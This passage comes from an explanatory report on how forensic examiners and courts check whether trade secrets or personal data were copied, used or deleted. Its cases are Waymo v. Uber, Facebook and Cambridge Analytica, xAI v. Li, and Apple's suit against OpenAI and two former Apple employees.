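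Stroz had also received devices that it never imaged. Waymo put the number at about a hundred hard drives. In October 2017, Waymo was still waiting for 118 of Levandowski's devices, according to BuzzFeed News' *Uber's Internal Investigation Into Allegedly Stolen Trade Secrets Was Just Made Public*.

Waymo received other evidence late or not at all. Uber did not tell Waymo about the five disks until June 2017, although three of its executives had known about them for more than a year. In September it produced about 15,000 emails and 85 gigabytes of other documents that had belonged to Levandowski. Hundreds of text messages between him and others involved in the sale had been deleted and were permanently lost.

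Alsup criticized both sides. He found that Uber had broken his earlier order by hiding the supposed destruction of the disks, and he planned to tell the jury. But he found that Uber had mostly complied with the orders to produce and return the files, and complained that Waymo had "whined" constantly. He left open whether Uber had meant to deprive Waymo of the lost evidence.

### How an expert recognises copying

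Failing to find a file at Uber could not show whether Uber's LiDAR used what was in it. That required comparing the products. In Waymo's first attempt, its expert, Gregory Kintz, relied on the misdirected drawings and a document that Otto had sent to Nevada regulators. He predicted that Uber's sensor would use a single lens to send and receive light, as Waymo's patents described. When Waymo was able to inspect Uber's current sensor, it found that the sensor did not use that design.

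The same inspection also helped Waymo on the placement of laser diodes. A diode can stick out past the edge of its circuit board, stop short of it or sit level with it. Alsup saw little significance in two companies choosing the same one of three well-known options. But both companies' designs also called for the same specific value, which is blacked out in the public version of the order. Waymo said it had reached that value through months of trial and error. An Uber engineer said it "was easy to type", which Alsup did not find credible.

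This persuaded Alsup that some of Waymo's information had probably ended up in Uber's designs. He still did not stop Uber from using the feature, because the evidence was too limited to justify the harm to Uber's project. Waymo had also overreached by claiming 121 trade secrets, the first of which Alsup dismissed as "Optics 101". By January 2018 only eight remained in the case.

An expert comparing source code must also decide which similarities matter. The expert usually first sets aside code that both companies could honestly have in common, such as open-source libraries, tool-generated code and instructions that a supplier's hardware requires. The expert then looks for literal copying, beginning with identical passages and distinctive mistakes like those in Bridgetree.

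Changing the names in a program is an easy way to disguise a copied passage. Suppose that two companies' driving programs contain these lines, which tell the car to brake when it is too close to the one in front:

| Program | Line of code |
|---|---|
| Original | `if gap < 1.85 * speed: brake(0.6)` |
| Rival | `if distance < 1.85 * velocity: slow_down(0.6)` |
| Either line after comparison software replaces the names | `if NAME < 1.85 * NAME: NAME(0.6)` |

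A search for identical text would miss this match, but comparison software can find it by replacing all the names with a placeholder. A programmer can defeat that method by rearranging the instructions or rewriting them in another language. The expert therefore also compares structure, meaning how each program divides up its work, which parts call which others and in what order, and how it organises its data. Structure takes much more effort to change than names, but structural similarities are also more likely to arise without copying.

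Parameters, such as the 1.85 and 0.6 above, often survive a rewrite because the program's performance depends on them. If a parameter is equally likely to take any of 100 values, two programmers working separately would pick the same one 1 per cent of the time. Given three such parameters, they would match on all three once in a million times. But an expert who compares 1,000 parameters should expect about ten matches even between unrelated programs. Matches may also be more common than this, because a preference for round numbers, a safety rule or the design of a common component can lead both programmers to the same value.

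The development history is often the best way to tell whether a figure was copied. Most software teams record who changed each line and when. If a team worked out the 1.85 figure itself, its records should show earlier values, road tests and perhaps an argument about whether the car braked too late. If a new employee from the rival company added the figure in their first week, with no tests behind it, copying is much more likely. RealPage lacked this kind of evidence. An incomplete history does not prove copying, since honest teams also keep poor records.

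A program's history also matters legally. Trade secret law allows a company to develop the same thing independently, or to study a rival's product to learn how it works. Two very similar programs may therefore both be lawful. A program may also use a stolen method without sharing any lines of code with the original. Uber gave an account of how it had developed its LiDAR independently, but left out what Levandowski had done. Alsup found this hard to accept, given how much Uber had paid for Levandowski.

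### The settlement and the software expert

The trial began in February 2018, and the companies settled early on the morning of its fifth day (Korosec, 2018, *Uber Settles Trade Secrets Lawsuit With Alphabet's Waymo Unit*). Uber gave Alphabet 0.34 per cent of its shares, worth about $244.8 million, and agreed not to build Waymo's technology into its future products (Fortune, 2018).

In a statement that Uber published, its new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, said he did not believe that any of Waymo's trade secrets had reached Uber or that Uber had used Waymo's proprietary information. He added that the company was taking steps with Waymo to make sure Uber's LiDAR and software contained only its own work.

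The settlement was confidential, but Uber later described one of these steps to its investors. The companies had jointly hired an independent software expert to help ensure that Uber's self-driving hardware and software did not misappropriate Waymo's intellectual property. Such an expert does not have to find the 14,000 files or establish what happened to the five disks.

In April 2019, shortly before its initial public offering, Uber disclosed that the expert's interim findings were mixed, according to Wccftech's *Uber to Face Costly Reckoning as Expert Review Finds Continued Infringement*. That November, Uber reported in a filing that the expert had made "adverse findings as to certain functions" in its self-driving software. Silicon UK's *Uber Still Using Waymo Technology* quotes the filing, which described the findings as final. Uber expected to have to pay a licence fee or change the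 design, and warned that changes could take substantial time and money and delay its vehicles.

Waymo told Reuters that the findings further confirmed its allegations. Uber declined to give details beyond its filing, according to the Reuters story carried by NDTV Gadgets 360, so it is unclear which functions were at issue, how closely they resembled Waymo's, or what the settlement counted as misappropriation. SiliconANGLE's *Expert finds Uber is still using Waymo self-driving car tech* (2019) reported that Uber was "once again" using Waymo's intellectual property, which went further than the filing. The filing did not specify when or how the disputed work had reached Uber.

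The earlier searches may have been careful despite the adverse findings. They were for particular files, which an engineer working from memory does not need, and the inspections during the lawsuit concentrated on LiDAR, while the adverse findings concerned software. Conversely, a laptop may hold many of a former employer's files that nobody ever used in a product. An owner who wants to know both whether its files are gone and whether a rival still benefits from them therefore needs two different examinations.

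Khosrowshahi distinguished between taking files and using them. In August 2019 prosecutors charged Levandowski with 33 counts of stealing trade secrets, and Newcomer and Chang (2019) reported in *Uber CEO Says It 'Sure Looked Like' Levandowski Took Google's Files* that Khosrowshahi said it "sure looked like" Levandowski had taken information from Google. Levandowski pleaded guilty to one count in 2020 and received a presidential pardon in January 2021.

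How Uber dealt with the expert's findings is less clear. The lengthy discussion of self-driving risks in its annual report for 2019 does not mention the expert, a licence fee or a redesign. Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora in January 2021 and later reached a deal to use Waymo's technology in its freight business.

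## Promised deletion checked afterwards: Facebook and Cambridge Analytica

The Facebook and Cambridge Analytica case concerned data protection rather than trade secrets. The disputed material was personal information about Facebook users, and regulators mainly wanted to know whether anyone had collected or used it unlawfully. But they faced much the same problem as an examiner clearing a rival's files from a company's computers, because they had to look for data that Cambridge Analytica should never have received and for the models it had built from that data. They started late because Facebook had demanded deletion in December 2015 and then relied on the recipients' assurances for more than two years.

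### From Kogan's app to Cambridge Analytica's models

Cambridge Analytica advised political campaigns in the United States. It belonged to SCL, a British group whose companies shared managers and staff. In 2014 Cambridge Analytica wanted to use Facebook data to predict voters' personalities. Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology researcher at the University of Cambridge, already had a Facebook app that could collect information about its users and their friends. Facebook had just stopped new apps from collecting friends' data.

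Kogan set up a company, Global Science Research (GSR), to do the work. The US securities regulator (SEC, 2019) later alleged in a complaint against Facebook that a survey firm paid about 270,000 people to take a personality test through the app. The app also collected their names, birthdays, locations and the pages they had "liked", along with the same details about their friends. Kogan used the test answers to work out which likes went with which personality traits, so that he could predict scores for friends who had never taken the test. By the end of May 2015, he had given Cambridge Analytica data on about 30 million Americans.

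According to Phillips, in *Opinion of the Commission*, a ruling of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), GSR's last deliveries included scores, the data it had used to train its scoring algorithm, and a record of who had liked any of about 500 pages that Cambridge Analytica had picked.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020), reported in its final letter to Parliament that the company matched people by name, date of birth and location, and merged Kogan's data into a larger database of voter files and commercial data. The company then used machine learning to create more scores, such as how partisan a person was, and applied them to everyone in the database.

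Suppose the database already listed a voter named Ann Miller, with her address and party. Kogan's data adds a personality score and the fact that she likes the National Rifle Association. An analyst trains a model on thousands of records like hers, then uses it to score her neighbour, who has never been on Facebook. Deleting Kogan's original file would leave Miller's score, the model and the neighbour's score in place. Kogan's name might not appear in any of them, so a keyword search could easily miss all three.

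### The certificates Facebook accepted

On 11 December 2015, The Guardian reported that Cambridge Analytica was using data from tens of millions of Facebook profiles. The same day, a Facebook employee told Kogan and the company to delete the data. The SEC alleged in its complaint that Kogan and the company changed their account of what he had passed on over the next sixteen months. The last column of this table also draws on the ICO's investigation.

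| Date | What Facebook heard | What came out later |
|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Kogan and Cambridge Analytica say he passed on personality scores. The company then says it has deleted what it received. | He had also passed on names, birthdays, locations and page likes. |
| June 2016 | Kogan certifies that he did pass on such data, and that he has deleted everything his app collected. | The ICO finds data that appears to come from GSR in several email accounts and on servers. |
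| April 2017 | Alexander Nix, Cambridge Analytica's chief executive, certifies that the company has deleted the data. | Employees tell the ICO that some models may have survived. |

The ICO used emails and interviews to reconstruct what the company had done. In early 2016, employees ran keyword searches on the servers to find and delete GSR's data. In April 2017, around the time Nix signed, they ran scripts to delete more of it from linked databases and backups. The scripts removed data in Amazon's cloud service and a database called "kogan_import", which had apparently survived for more than a year after the company told Facebook that the data was gone.

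Nix certified that the company had "accounted for and permanently deleted and destroyed" the data in active and redundant storage. He may have believed this, but the ICO found emails in which staff were still trying to establish whether they had deleted the data and its derivatives, and evidence of confusion about how well the deletion had worked. In RealPage, Bean lied in his sworn statement about what he had done, whereas Cambridge Analytica's records were so disordered that even an honest executive could not have known whether the certificate was true.

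The timing also counts against the certificate. The ICO's *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018) reported that employees had tried to delete the data at various points until just after the office announced its investigation. Elizabeth Denham, the Information Commissioner, announced the formal investigation in May 2017. If that was the announcement in question, employees were still trying to delete the data a month after Nix had certified that it no longer existed.

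Facebook had also asked Cambridge Analytica to delete anything derived from the data. In May 2018 the Guardian reported, citing leaked emails, that Cambridge Analytica had agreed to delete the data but had not agreed to delete the derivatives, according to the Benton Institute's *Cambridge Analytica kept Facebook data models through US election*. Engadget's summary of the story, *Cambridge Analytica's Facebook data models survived until 2017* (2018), reports that former employees said the company kept its models in a "hidden corner" of a server until an audit in March 2017. These are press allegations, but they are consistent with what employees told the ICO.

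Facebook asked even less of Christopher Wylie, a former Cambridge Analytica employee who became the main whistleblower. Wylie said he only had to tick a box on a form and post it back, and that nobody checked his computers or storage, according to a newspaper report reprinted by ZNetwork. A form like this records a promise, but Facebook can't tell from it which devices the signer searched, what they looked for or whether anyone else had a copy.

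### Facebook's auditors and the ICO's warrant

In March 2018 journalists produced evidence that copies still existed. The Observer reported that a New York Times team had viewed some of the raw data and that copies could be found online. Channel 4 News obtained a cache of the data from a Cambridge Analytica source, according to Business Insider. Seeing the data can show that at least one copy survived, but not whether it came from Cambridge Analytica's servers, Kogan or a former employee's laptop.

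On 16 March Facebook suspended Cambridge Analytica and SCL from its platform. According to KQED, Facebook's deputy general counsel, Paul Grewal, said the company had heard several days earlier that some of the data had not been deleted, despite the certificates. Cambridge Analytica denied wrongdoing.

Three days later, Facebook hired Stroz Friedberg, the firm that had reviewed Levandowski's devices before Uber bought Otto. Facebook announced in *Pursuing Forensic Audits to Investigate Cambridge Analytica Claims* (2018) that Cambridge Analytica had agreed to give the auditors complete access to its servers and systems. The auditors were in Cambridge Analytica's London office that evening, but they left when the ICO, which was seeking a warrant to search the premises itself, asked them to stand down.

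The ICO had good reasons to step in, because Stroz was working for Facebook, which the ICO was also investigating. An auditor who answered to Facebook could have seen the evidence before the regulator did. The ICO later fined Facebook £500,000, partly for not doing enough to make sure that people who held the data deleted it, according to Out-Law News. Damian Collins, chair of the parliamentary committee investigating the affair, also wanted "the proper authorities" to do the work, Fortune (2018) reported.

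But the ICO did not begin its search until 8 p.m. on 23 March, four days after the auditors left. That was a long time to leave the servers with a company suspected of keeping data it had promised to delete. At one location, investigators found disconnected and physically damaged servers. Denham did not report who had damaged them or when, so the damage may not have happened in those four days. Still, it would have been safer for a neutral forensic examiner to image the servers at once and hold the images unread until the warrant was granted, much as in Quotient v. Toon.

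The ICO had put parts of Facebook's own investigation on hold. In October 2018 a Facebook spokesperson still hoped that the ICO would let the company audit Cambridge Analytica's servers, according to Good Morning America. A year later Facebook agreed to pay the fine without admitting liability, and the ICO (2019) then announced that the paused parts of the investigation could resume.

### What the ICO seized and found

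The search in March lasted until three in the morning, and the ICO later searched other premises under a second warrant. Its 2018 report listed 85 pieces of seized equipment, including servers, and 700 terabytes of data. In the 2020 letter, Denham listed 42 laptops and computers, 31 servers, the same 700 terabytes and more than 300,000 documents, along with paper records and cloud storage. These totals cover the whole investigation into political campaigning and include material that former employees, the University of Cambridge and others gave voluntarily.

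Some of the devices were encrypted or damaged. Specialists examined the damaged servers component by component to recover what they could. Investigators then worked backwards through emails, contracts, invoices, datasets, models and code samples to build a timeline, and compared it with what witnesses had told them. Nix and Kogan refused to be interviewed.

The ICO called this a reverse engineering exercise. Its main aim was to understand how the company had processed personal data and whether someone else could repeat the method. It was not designed as a deletion audit, which is partly why questions about surviving copies have less complete answers.

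The clearest finding on the original data is in the 2018 report, where the ICO concluded that Cambridge Analytica had failed to delete all the Facebook data in a timely manner, despite assurances that it had. By 2020 investigators had also found excerpts of what appeared to be Kogan's data at various stages of processing. Denham did not report finding the full set on Cambridge Analytica's servers. Some of the material came from other people, so the excerpts alone don't show that the company still had the data when the ICO arrived.

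Investigators also found the data on servers and in people's Gmail accounts, and saw evidence that someone had shared it with the University of Cambridge, the University of Toronto and a company called Eunoia Technologies. They could not always tell whether a given file came from Kogan's app, because some of the material was anonymised and Cambridge Analytica had bought large amounts of similar data from commercial suppliers.

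Employees confirmed to the ICO that some models derived from the Facebook data might not have been deleted. This is weaker evidence than finding a surviving model and tracing it to that data. Investigators learned how the models worked and found that the company had built them mostly with free, widely used software, and that some of its own staff doubted the results. The predictions were probably much less accurate for people whose data had not been used in training. This makes the models less alarming than the company's advertising suggested, but a model can be wrongly obtained even if its predictions are poor.

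The ICO could not determine which GSR data, if any, campaigns had used, but it suspected that some had used it, including in the 2016 US presidential election. It also found plans to move data abroad to avoid its scrutiny, but after checking with foreign regulators it concluded that the company had closed before carrying them out. A former member of the parliamentary committee complained in Byline Times (2020) that the letter was limited in scope and neglected newer evidence about the Trump campaign's targeting of Black voters.

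Going further than the ICO, Phillips wrote in the FTC's opinion that other people or companies still had the data or models based on it. He did not identify them, and the FTC accepted the claim as fact because Cambridge Analytica, by then bankrupt, never answered the complaint. In November 2019, the FTC's *Final Order* required Cambridge Analytica to destroy the data and everything derived from it, including algorithms, and to swear that it had done so.

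The ICO also had to dispose of its own copies. It began returning seized items to SCL's administrators, after destroying data, models and derivatives where necessary. Nobody would claim several of the items, so the ICO arranged for its forensic contractor to destroy them. It also required the people it had contacted to certify that they had deleted any data they held. These people may have taken this more seriously than Facebook's form, since lying to a regulator is riskier, but Denham's letter does not mention any forensic check of their certificates.

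### What an earlier examination could have caught

In January 2016, Facebook could have told Cambridge Analytica to accept a neutral forensic examiner or lose access to the platform. Facebook had some leverage, because Cambridge Analytica was one of its advertising clients. It also had grounds for suspicion. The SEC alleged that in September 2015 members of Facebook's political advertising team had called Cambridge Analytica a "sketchy (to say the least)" company and asked for an investigation into whether it was collecting user data without permission.

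The examiner would very probably have found the kogan_import database, since it had Kogan's name in its title. Facebook would then have learned about the raw data immediately, rather than in June, when Kogan admitted it. An examiner who listed every server, backup and cloud account before searching could also have found much of what employees were still deleting in April 2017.

Hash values would have been much less useful here than for the manufacturer's design files, since the company had loaded Kogan's data into databases and merged it with other records. Searching for the 500 or so Facebook pages that Cambridge Analytica had picked would have been a better test, because few other datasets would record likes for the same list. To find the models, the examiner would have needed a data scientist to read the company's code and see which programs had used Kogan's data and where they had saved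 the results. Even if Ann Miller's score had an uninformative label, the program that created it would have shown where it came from.

Cambridge Analytica could reasonably have objected to the burden of an examination and to letting Facebook's auditor study its models. The ICO's investigation took more than three years and at times occupied more than 40 investigators full-time. But the ICO was investigating 30 organisations, and an examiner who had to look into only Kogan's data at one company would have had far less work. The examiner could also have reported to Facebook without disclosing how the models worked.

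A check that found none of the data in January 2016 would not have settled whether Cambridge Analytica was still benefiting from it. The SEC alleged that between August and November that year, some Facebook staff knew the company was naming advertising audiences after personality traits for certain clients. Those names were a good reason to check again, but they would not have proved that the company was using Kogan's data, because it had also discussed running similar surveys of its own.

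The largest gap would have been the copies outside Cambridge Analytica. In the autumn of 2014, more than a year before Facebook demanded deletion, Kogan gave data on about 30 million Americans to another business, which the SEC calls "Company A". Company A was probably Eunoia, since the ICO describes a transfer of about the same size to Eunoia. GSR also kept its original dataset. Kogan could have sent copies to others without leaving a trace on Cambridge Analytica's computers.

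An examiner would therefore have had to start with Kogan's devices, accounts and contracts, identify everyone who had received the data, and ask each of them for access. Facebook had no court order to make them agree. When it finally asked in March 2018, Kogan verbally agreed to an audit and Wylie declined.

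## Forensic orders in disputes between AI companies: xAI v. Li and Apple v. Liu

Facebook could only ask Kogan and Wylie to open their devices to an auditor. A company that sues can often get a court order within days, but the order may cover only the person it has sued. In 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, won an order to search the devices and accounts of a former engineer, Xuechen Li, but it never got access to the systems of OpenAI, the rival that had offered him a job. In 2026 Apple sued OpenAI together with two former Apple employees, in a dispute about hardware rather than AI models. No court has decided whether anyone took a trade secret in either dispute.

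### The missing password

Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first 20 or so engineers and helped train Grok, its AI model. xAI's *Complaint* (2025) alleges that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to personal storage shortly before leaving for OpenAI. The dates below come from the complaint and the court record, except for the FBI search. *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary on the case by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, says Li described the search in his own filings.

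| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 July | Li copies the files and deletes his browser history and system logs |
| 28 July | He resigns, having accepted a job at OpenAI |
| 1 August | He signs a certificate that he has returned xAI's material |
| 11 August | xAI finds the copying in its security logs and writes to him; he changes the password of the account he copied the files to |
| 14 and 15 August | He admits the copying at meetings with xAI and in a handwritten statement |
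| 18 August | He agrees to let xAI's forensic expert search his devices and accounts |
| 27 August | The FBI searches his home, car and hotel room |
| 28 August | xAI sues him |
| 2 September | The court issues a temporary restraining order |

The certificate of 1 August was partly a deletion certification. In it, Li confirmed that he had complied with his employment agreement, which required him to return xAI's information and delete any copies from his own systems. He also agreed to give xAI access to those systems to check. xAI says it relied on the certificate and let him leave without investigating further. Its security software had already recorded the copying, but nobody at xAI noticed until ten days after he signed. Checking the logs before his last day would have cost xAI less than the litigation that followed.

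On paper, the agreement of 18 August allowed a forensic firm hired by xAI or its lawyers to image Li's devices and accounts, and allowed xAI to delete its confidential information from them. The search could also cover his notes and messages about AI, xAI's competitors or his field of work in general, even if they contained nothing confidential.

But xAI says that Li left out the new password for the account he had copied the files to. While examining his devices, it also found several accounts he had not mentioned, including some to which he had uploaded xAI material. His lawyer replied that Li did not remember those accounts or the password, which he had changed a week earlier. xAI therefore could not search the accounts where it knew its files had gone.

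### The order of 2 September

Judge Rita Lin issued her order five days after xAI sued. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025) dealt directly with the problems that had defeated the August agreement:

1. Within three business days, Li had to surrender his personal devices, online storage and other storage media for up to 14 days, so that a forensic examination could find and remove xAI's confidential information. He could buy new devices and open new accounts, but could not move anything to them from the old ones.
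2. By the same deadline, he had to return any paper copies and list every personal location, device, account and storage medium where xAI's information was or had ever been.
3. He had to provide all his passwords and security codes and leave them unchanged during the 14 days. If he said he had forgotten one, he had to help xAI to reset it.
4. He could not log in to the old devices and accounts, or delete or alter anything on them, including emails, text messages and forensic artifacts.
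5. He could not do any work on generative AI for OpenAI or another competitor until xAI had confirmed the deletion of all its confidential information in his possession, custody or control.
6. He had to answer written questions under oath within seven days and give a deposition within ten.

The terms on devices and accounts applied only to those that Li had created or used since he started at xAI.

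Lin's order requires whoever examines the devices to do the deleting, so that Li could not destroy evidence as Bean did in RealPage. Unlike the English court's order in Gallagher, it does not require the examiner to save an image first. xAI would probably have kept one anyway, because it needed the evidence.

The list of places was potentially the most useful part of the order. It covered anywhere the information had ever been, so it could lead the examiner to a borrowed laptop or an old cloud account that left no trace on Li's phone. The list depended on Li being reliable, but he would have been in serious trouble if xAI later found a place he had left out.

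The ban on AI work gave xAI unusual power because the order left xAI to confirm that its own files were gone, and did not name an examiner or require a neutral one. xAI benefited each week that an experienced engineer could not work for a competitor, so it had little reason to hurry. In Allergan v. Merz, the defendant also had to finish a clean-up before it could return to normal business, but the judge decided when to lift the restrictions.

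Lin also set no test for confirming the deletion. She used the definition of confidential information in Li's employment agreement, which covers "any and all confidential knowledge, data or information" belonging to xAI and specifically includes know-how. Li cannot delete what he remembers about training Grok. Lin presumably had files in mind, but a hostile reading of the definition would let xAI withhold confirmation indefinitely. An even broader ban barred Li, until xAI confirmed the deletion, from discussing generative AI with any employee, supplier or customer of OpenAI or another competitor. OpenAI's customers include a large share of the people he was likely to meet.

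This power was limited. The order was due to expire on 7 October unless Lin or the parties extended it, so xAI could not wait indefinitely. Li could also have asked Lin to change the terms.

### Self-incrimination

During the search, FBI agents had taken three phones, several computers and a flash drive from Li and told him he was the subject of a criminal investigation. Stealing trade secrets is a federal crime that carries up to ten years in prison. At the hearing on 2 September, Li's lawyer accepted that Lin would issue an order but warned that parts of it could force Li to incriminate himself, according to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025). The lawyer also said that other parts could require access to electronics that Li no longer had.

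The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution lets people refuse to give testimony that could help convict them of a crime. Files that Li copied voluntarily are not testimony, so the right does not protect their contents. But handing them over can amount to testimony, because it shows prosecutors that the files exist, that Li has them and that he knows where they are. A signed list of every account that had held xAI's code would give them even more information.

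The bans on using the information, deleting anything and working on generative AI did not appear to Lin to raise this problem, since Li could obey them by doing nothing. She gave him until the next day to say which of the other terms he refused to follow. An examiner most needed him to follow those other terms, because they covered the devices, the passwords, the list and the sworn answers.

Li objected to many of xAI's requests, and his lawyers argued that xAI had designed them to help the prosecution. On 9 September Lin ruled that Li had to attend his deposition and respond to the requests but could claim the right question by question, Beck Reed Riden reported. She also let xAI start seeking evidence from third parties.

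A civil court may hold a person's silence against them, much as Mazzant held the missing files against Enterprise in RealPage. This adverse inference could help xAI win its case against Li, but an examiner could not use it to find which account holds a second copy. Cloud companies can supply some evidence, such as login times, but a federal privacy law generally stops them from giving a customer's files to a private litigant without consent. The login records might show that someone opened the account from an unfamiliar computer in August, but the examiner would still have to find that computer.

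Lin dealt separately with messages between Li and his lawyers. His phone may well have held some, since he had hired a criminal defence lawyer by mid-August. If he objected that such messages were privileged, he had to list the privileged items and produce everything else another way. Lin suggested having a third party image the devices and produce the contents with the privileged parts blacked out. This was the closest the order came to using a neutral forensic examiner, though it did not specify who would choose the third party. Imaging by a third party would not have solved the self-incrimination problem, because Li would still have had to identify his devices and hand over their contents.

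The hearing on a longer-lasting preliminary injunction moved from 7 October to 2 December 2025. Lin's order let the two sides agree to postpone it only if they also agreed to extend the restrictions, so Li probably remained under them until then. It is unclear what happened after that, and whether xAI ever opened the locked account or confirmed the deletion. OpenAI had withdrawn Li's job offer by then, so the ban mattered less to the company.

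### Why xAI could not search OpenAI

OpenAI was not a defendant in Li's case, so the searches Lin ordered covered only Li's own devices and accounts. If Li had emailed a file to someone at OpenAI, his sent messages might have shown it, but only OpenAI's systems could show whether the recipient had opened the file, passed it on or used it to train a model. xAI could have demanded some documents from OpenAI as a third party, but judges are reluctant to make an outsider open its source code to a competitor, so xAI needed its own claim against OpenAI to search more widely.

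xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, and the case went to Judge Lin, who was also hearing xAI v. Li. xAI pointed to eight engineers and executives who had left for OpenAI around the same time. One of them, Jimmy Fraiture, had allegedly copied source code to a personal device. OpenAI replied that Li had never worked there and that Fraiture had deleted whatever he downloaded before he joined, Beck Reed Riden reported. A forensic examination of Fraiture's devices could have tested the deletion claim, but the case did not reach that stage. In January 2026 Lin was considering whether to pause discovery, according to Daily Journal's *Federal judge weighs staying discovery in xAI suit against OpenAI* (2026).

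She dismissed the suit on 24 February. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, as quoted in MLex's *OpenAI wins dismissal of xAI trade secret US lawsuit* (2026). xAI had alleged that Li and Fraiture copied its code, but it had not alleged facts suggesting that OpenAI encouraged them or that they used the code at OpenAI. xAI's lawyers had argued that they could not get evidence of encouragement before discovery, according to Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend*.

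Lin let xAI amend its complaint but refused to give it six months to investigate, because it should have investigated before suing (Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026)). The amended complaint relied partly on OpenAI's interviews with Li. Lin dismissed it on 15 June, this time without permission to amend. She reasoned that asking candidates about their past work is a routine part of hiring, and that allowing the claim could expose employers to a lawsuit whenever they asked (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026)).

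This is hard on a company whose secrets have reached a competitor, since most of the proof will be on the competitor's computers. But the opposite rule would be worse, because AI engineers change jobs often. If a few departures and a suspicious download were enough to justify an inspection, any large AI company could inspect its rivals' code several times a year. California law is particularly strict about what a company must show. A company there cannot win by arguing that a former employee will inevitably use its secrets in a similar new job, and possessing a secret is not in itself misappropriation.

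Beck Reed Riden also points out that xAI's success against Li may have hurt its case against OpenAI. The order barred Li from working on generative AI at OpenAI, and the firm says OpenAI then revoked his offer. Because Li never started work there, Judge Lin had no reason to infer that OpenAI had used anything Li took. The order was probably still worth having, since letting Li start work just to improve a later lawsuit would have been a strange choice for xAI.

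An owner can sometimes get further by studying the rival's product from outside. In WeRide v. Huang (2019), a California federal court considered whether a new company, AllRide, was using WeRide's self-driving code. AllRide had demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after a key employee left WeRide, and WeRide's expert said that nobody could have developed them independently in that time. AllRide had also mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did, while most competitors put it elsewhere. The expert testified that WeRide's code would be useful only with the radar in that position. The court granted a preliminary injunction without a direct comparison of the code.

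This argument would be much harder to make about a language model. AI companies release more capable models all the time, so a sudden improvement is weak evidence of theft. A chatbot also has no visible part, like a roof-mounted radar, that could reveal the code behind it.

### Apple v. Liu

Apple sued OpenAI from the start, along with OpenAI's hardware subsidiary, io Products, and two former Apple employees, Chang Liu and Tang Yew Tan. Liu had worked on sensitive products as an electrical engineer at Apple for eight years before joining OpenAI in January 2026, according to Apple's complaint (2026). Apple says it has forensic evidence that he opened its internal network folders after leaving and kept Apple devices. It also cites messages on devices used by other former employees. *Apple's Trade Secret Claims Could Disrupt OpenAI's Hardware Plans*, a summary by the law firm Lowenstein Sandler,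 notes that these claims are unproven.

Apple could collect much of this evidence from its own network and equipment without a court order. It also made allegations about conduct inside OpenAI, which Lin had found missing from xAI's case. Apple says the individual defendants used its information to develop OpenAI's hardware and told new recruits how to avoid scrutiny when leaving Apple.

In August, Apple asked for a preliminary injunction allowing it to forensically inspect OpenAI's devices and accounts and recover any confidential information. 9to5Mac reported that, according to Apple, OpenAI had agreed to three of its five requests but the two sides could not settle the other two. Apple argued that the harm would become harder to undo every day as OpenAI built what it had learned into its designs.

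Judge Edward Davila dealt first with Apple's separate request for early discovery. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) describes his order of 13 October:

| What Apple wanted | What Davila decided |
|---|---|
| Forensic images that the defendants had already collected | Granted |
| Documents used to guide OpenAI's interviews of Apple staff for hardware jobs | Granted |
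| Chat messages between Liu and Alyssa Peng since 1 January 2026 | Granted |
| Depositions of Liu, Tan and Peng | Granted |
| All OpenAI's research documents on metal finishes, power management or batteries for consumer hardware | Refused at this stage, and left to ordinary discovery |
| Anything that depended on the term "Apple Originated Information" | Postponed until Apple offered a narrower definition |

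The defendants had 14 days to respond, or five for material they had already collected. They had accused Apple of trying to "rummage" through a competitor's files. Davila thought the accusation was "not entirely frivolous" and accepted that complying would be a heavy burden. But Apple had already given the defendants a preliminary list of its secrets, and he agreed that logs and metadata might disappear if Apple had to wait.

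The two sides' experts had already disagreed about Liu's devices. Apple's expert concluded that in March 2026 Liu had used a file containing an Apple trade secret. The expert also reported that in June Liu told Peng to have Apple-issued devices "restored" and then start using them more. Restoring a phone or laptop to its factory settings usually makes the old contents unrecoverable. The defendants responded that Apple did not claim either of them had actually deleted or restored anything. Their expert found no evidence that Liu had used an alleged trade secret file with any AI platform.

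These findings do not necessarily conflict. Liu could have opened a file in March without putting it into a chatbot, and the suggested restoration may never have been carried out. Davila declined to decide between the experts at this stage. He did not need to, since the risk of losing evidence was enough to justify early access to the images.

The next day OpenAI agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to have forensic images made of 14 employees' devices, according to Levytam's *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (2026). Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026) reported that Davila had said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction. A company can safely agree not to use something it says it does not have, so the promise is not an admission that OpenAI had the secrets, although the headline of AppleInsider's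 *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026) suggested it was.

Imaging 14 people's devices is a much broader start than xAI managed, and it should preserve evidence of files that passed between colleagues. But if the imaging stops there, it will miss the devices of anyone else who worked on the product. It will also miss OpenAI's shared design files, whose history might show whether an engineer used an Apple document.

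Later that month, Davila granted more of Apple's requests, covering how OpenAI employees use devices and tools and how the company recruits (AppleInsider, *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information*, 2026). He also set the trial for 19 July 2027 (Sellers, *A trial date is set in Apple and OpenAI's ongoing legal battle*, 2026).

### What a neutral examiner would have changed

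A neutral forensic examiner would have helped Li most at the end of the search, when the examiner could have removed xAI's files and certified the result to Lin. Li's freedom to work would then have depended on someone with no stake in keeping him away from OpenAI. The examiner could also have kept xAI from reading Li's personal messages and unrelated research notes, which the August agreement allowed it to see.

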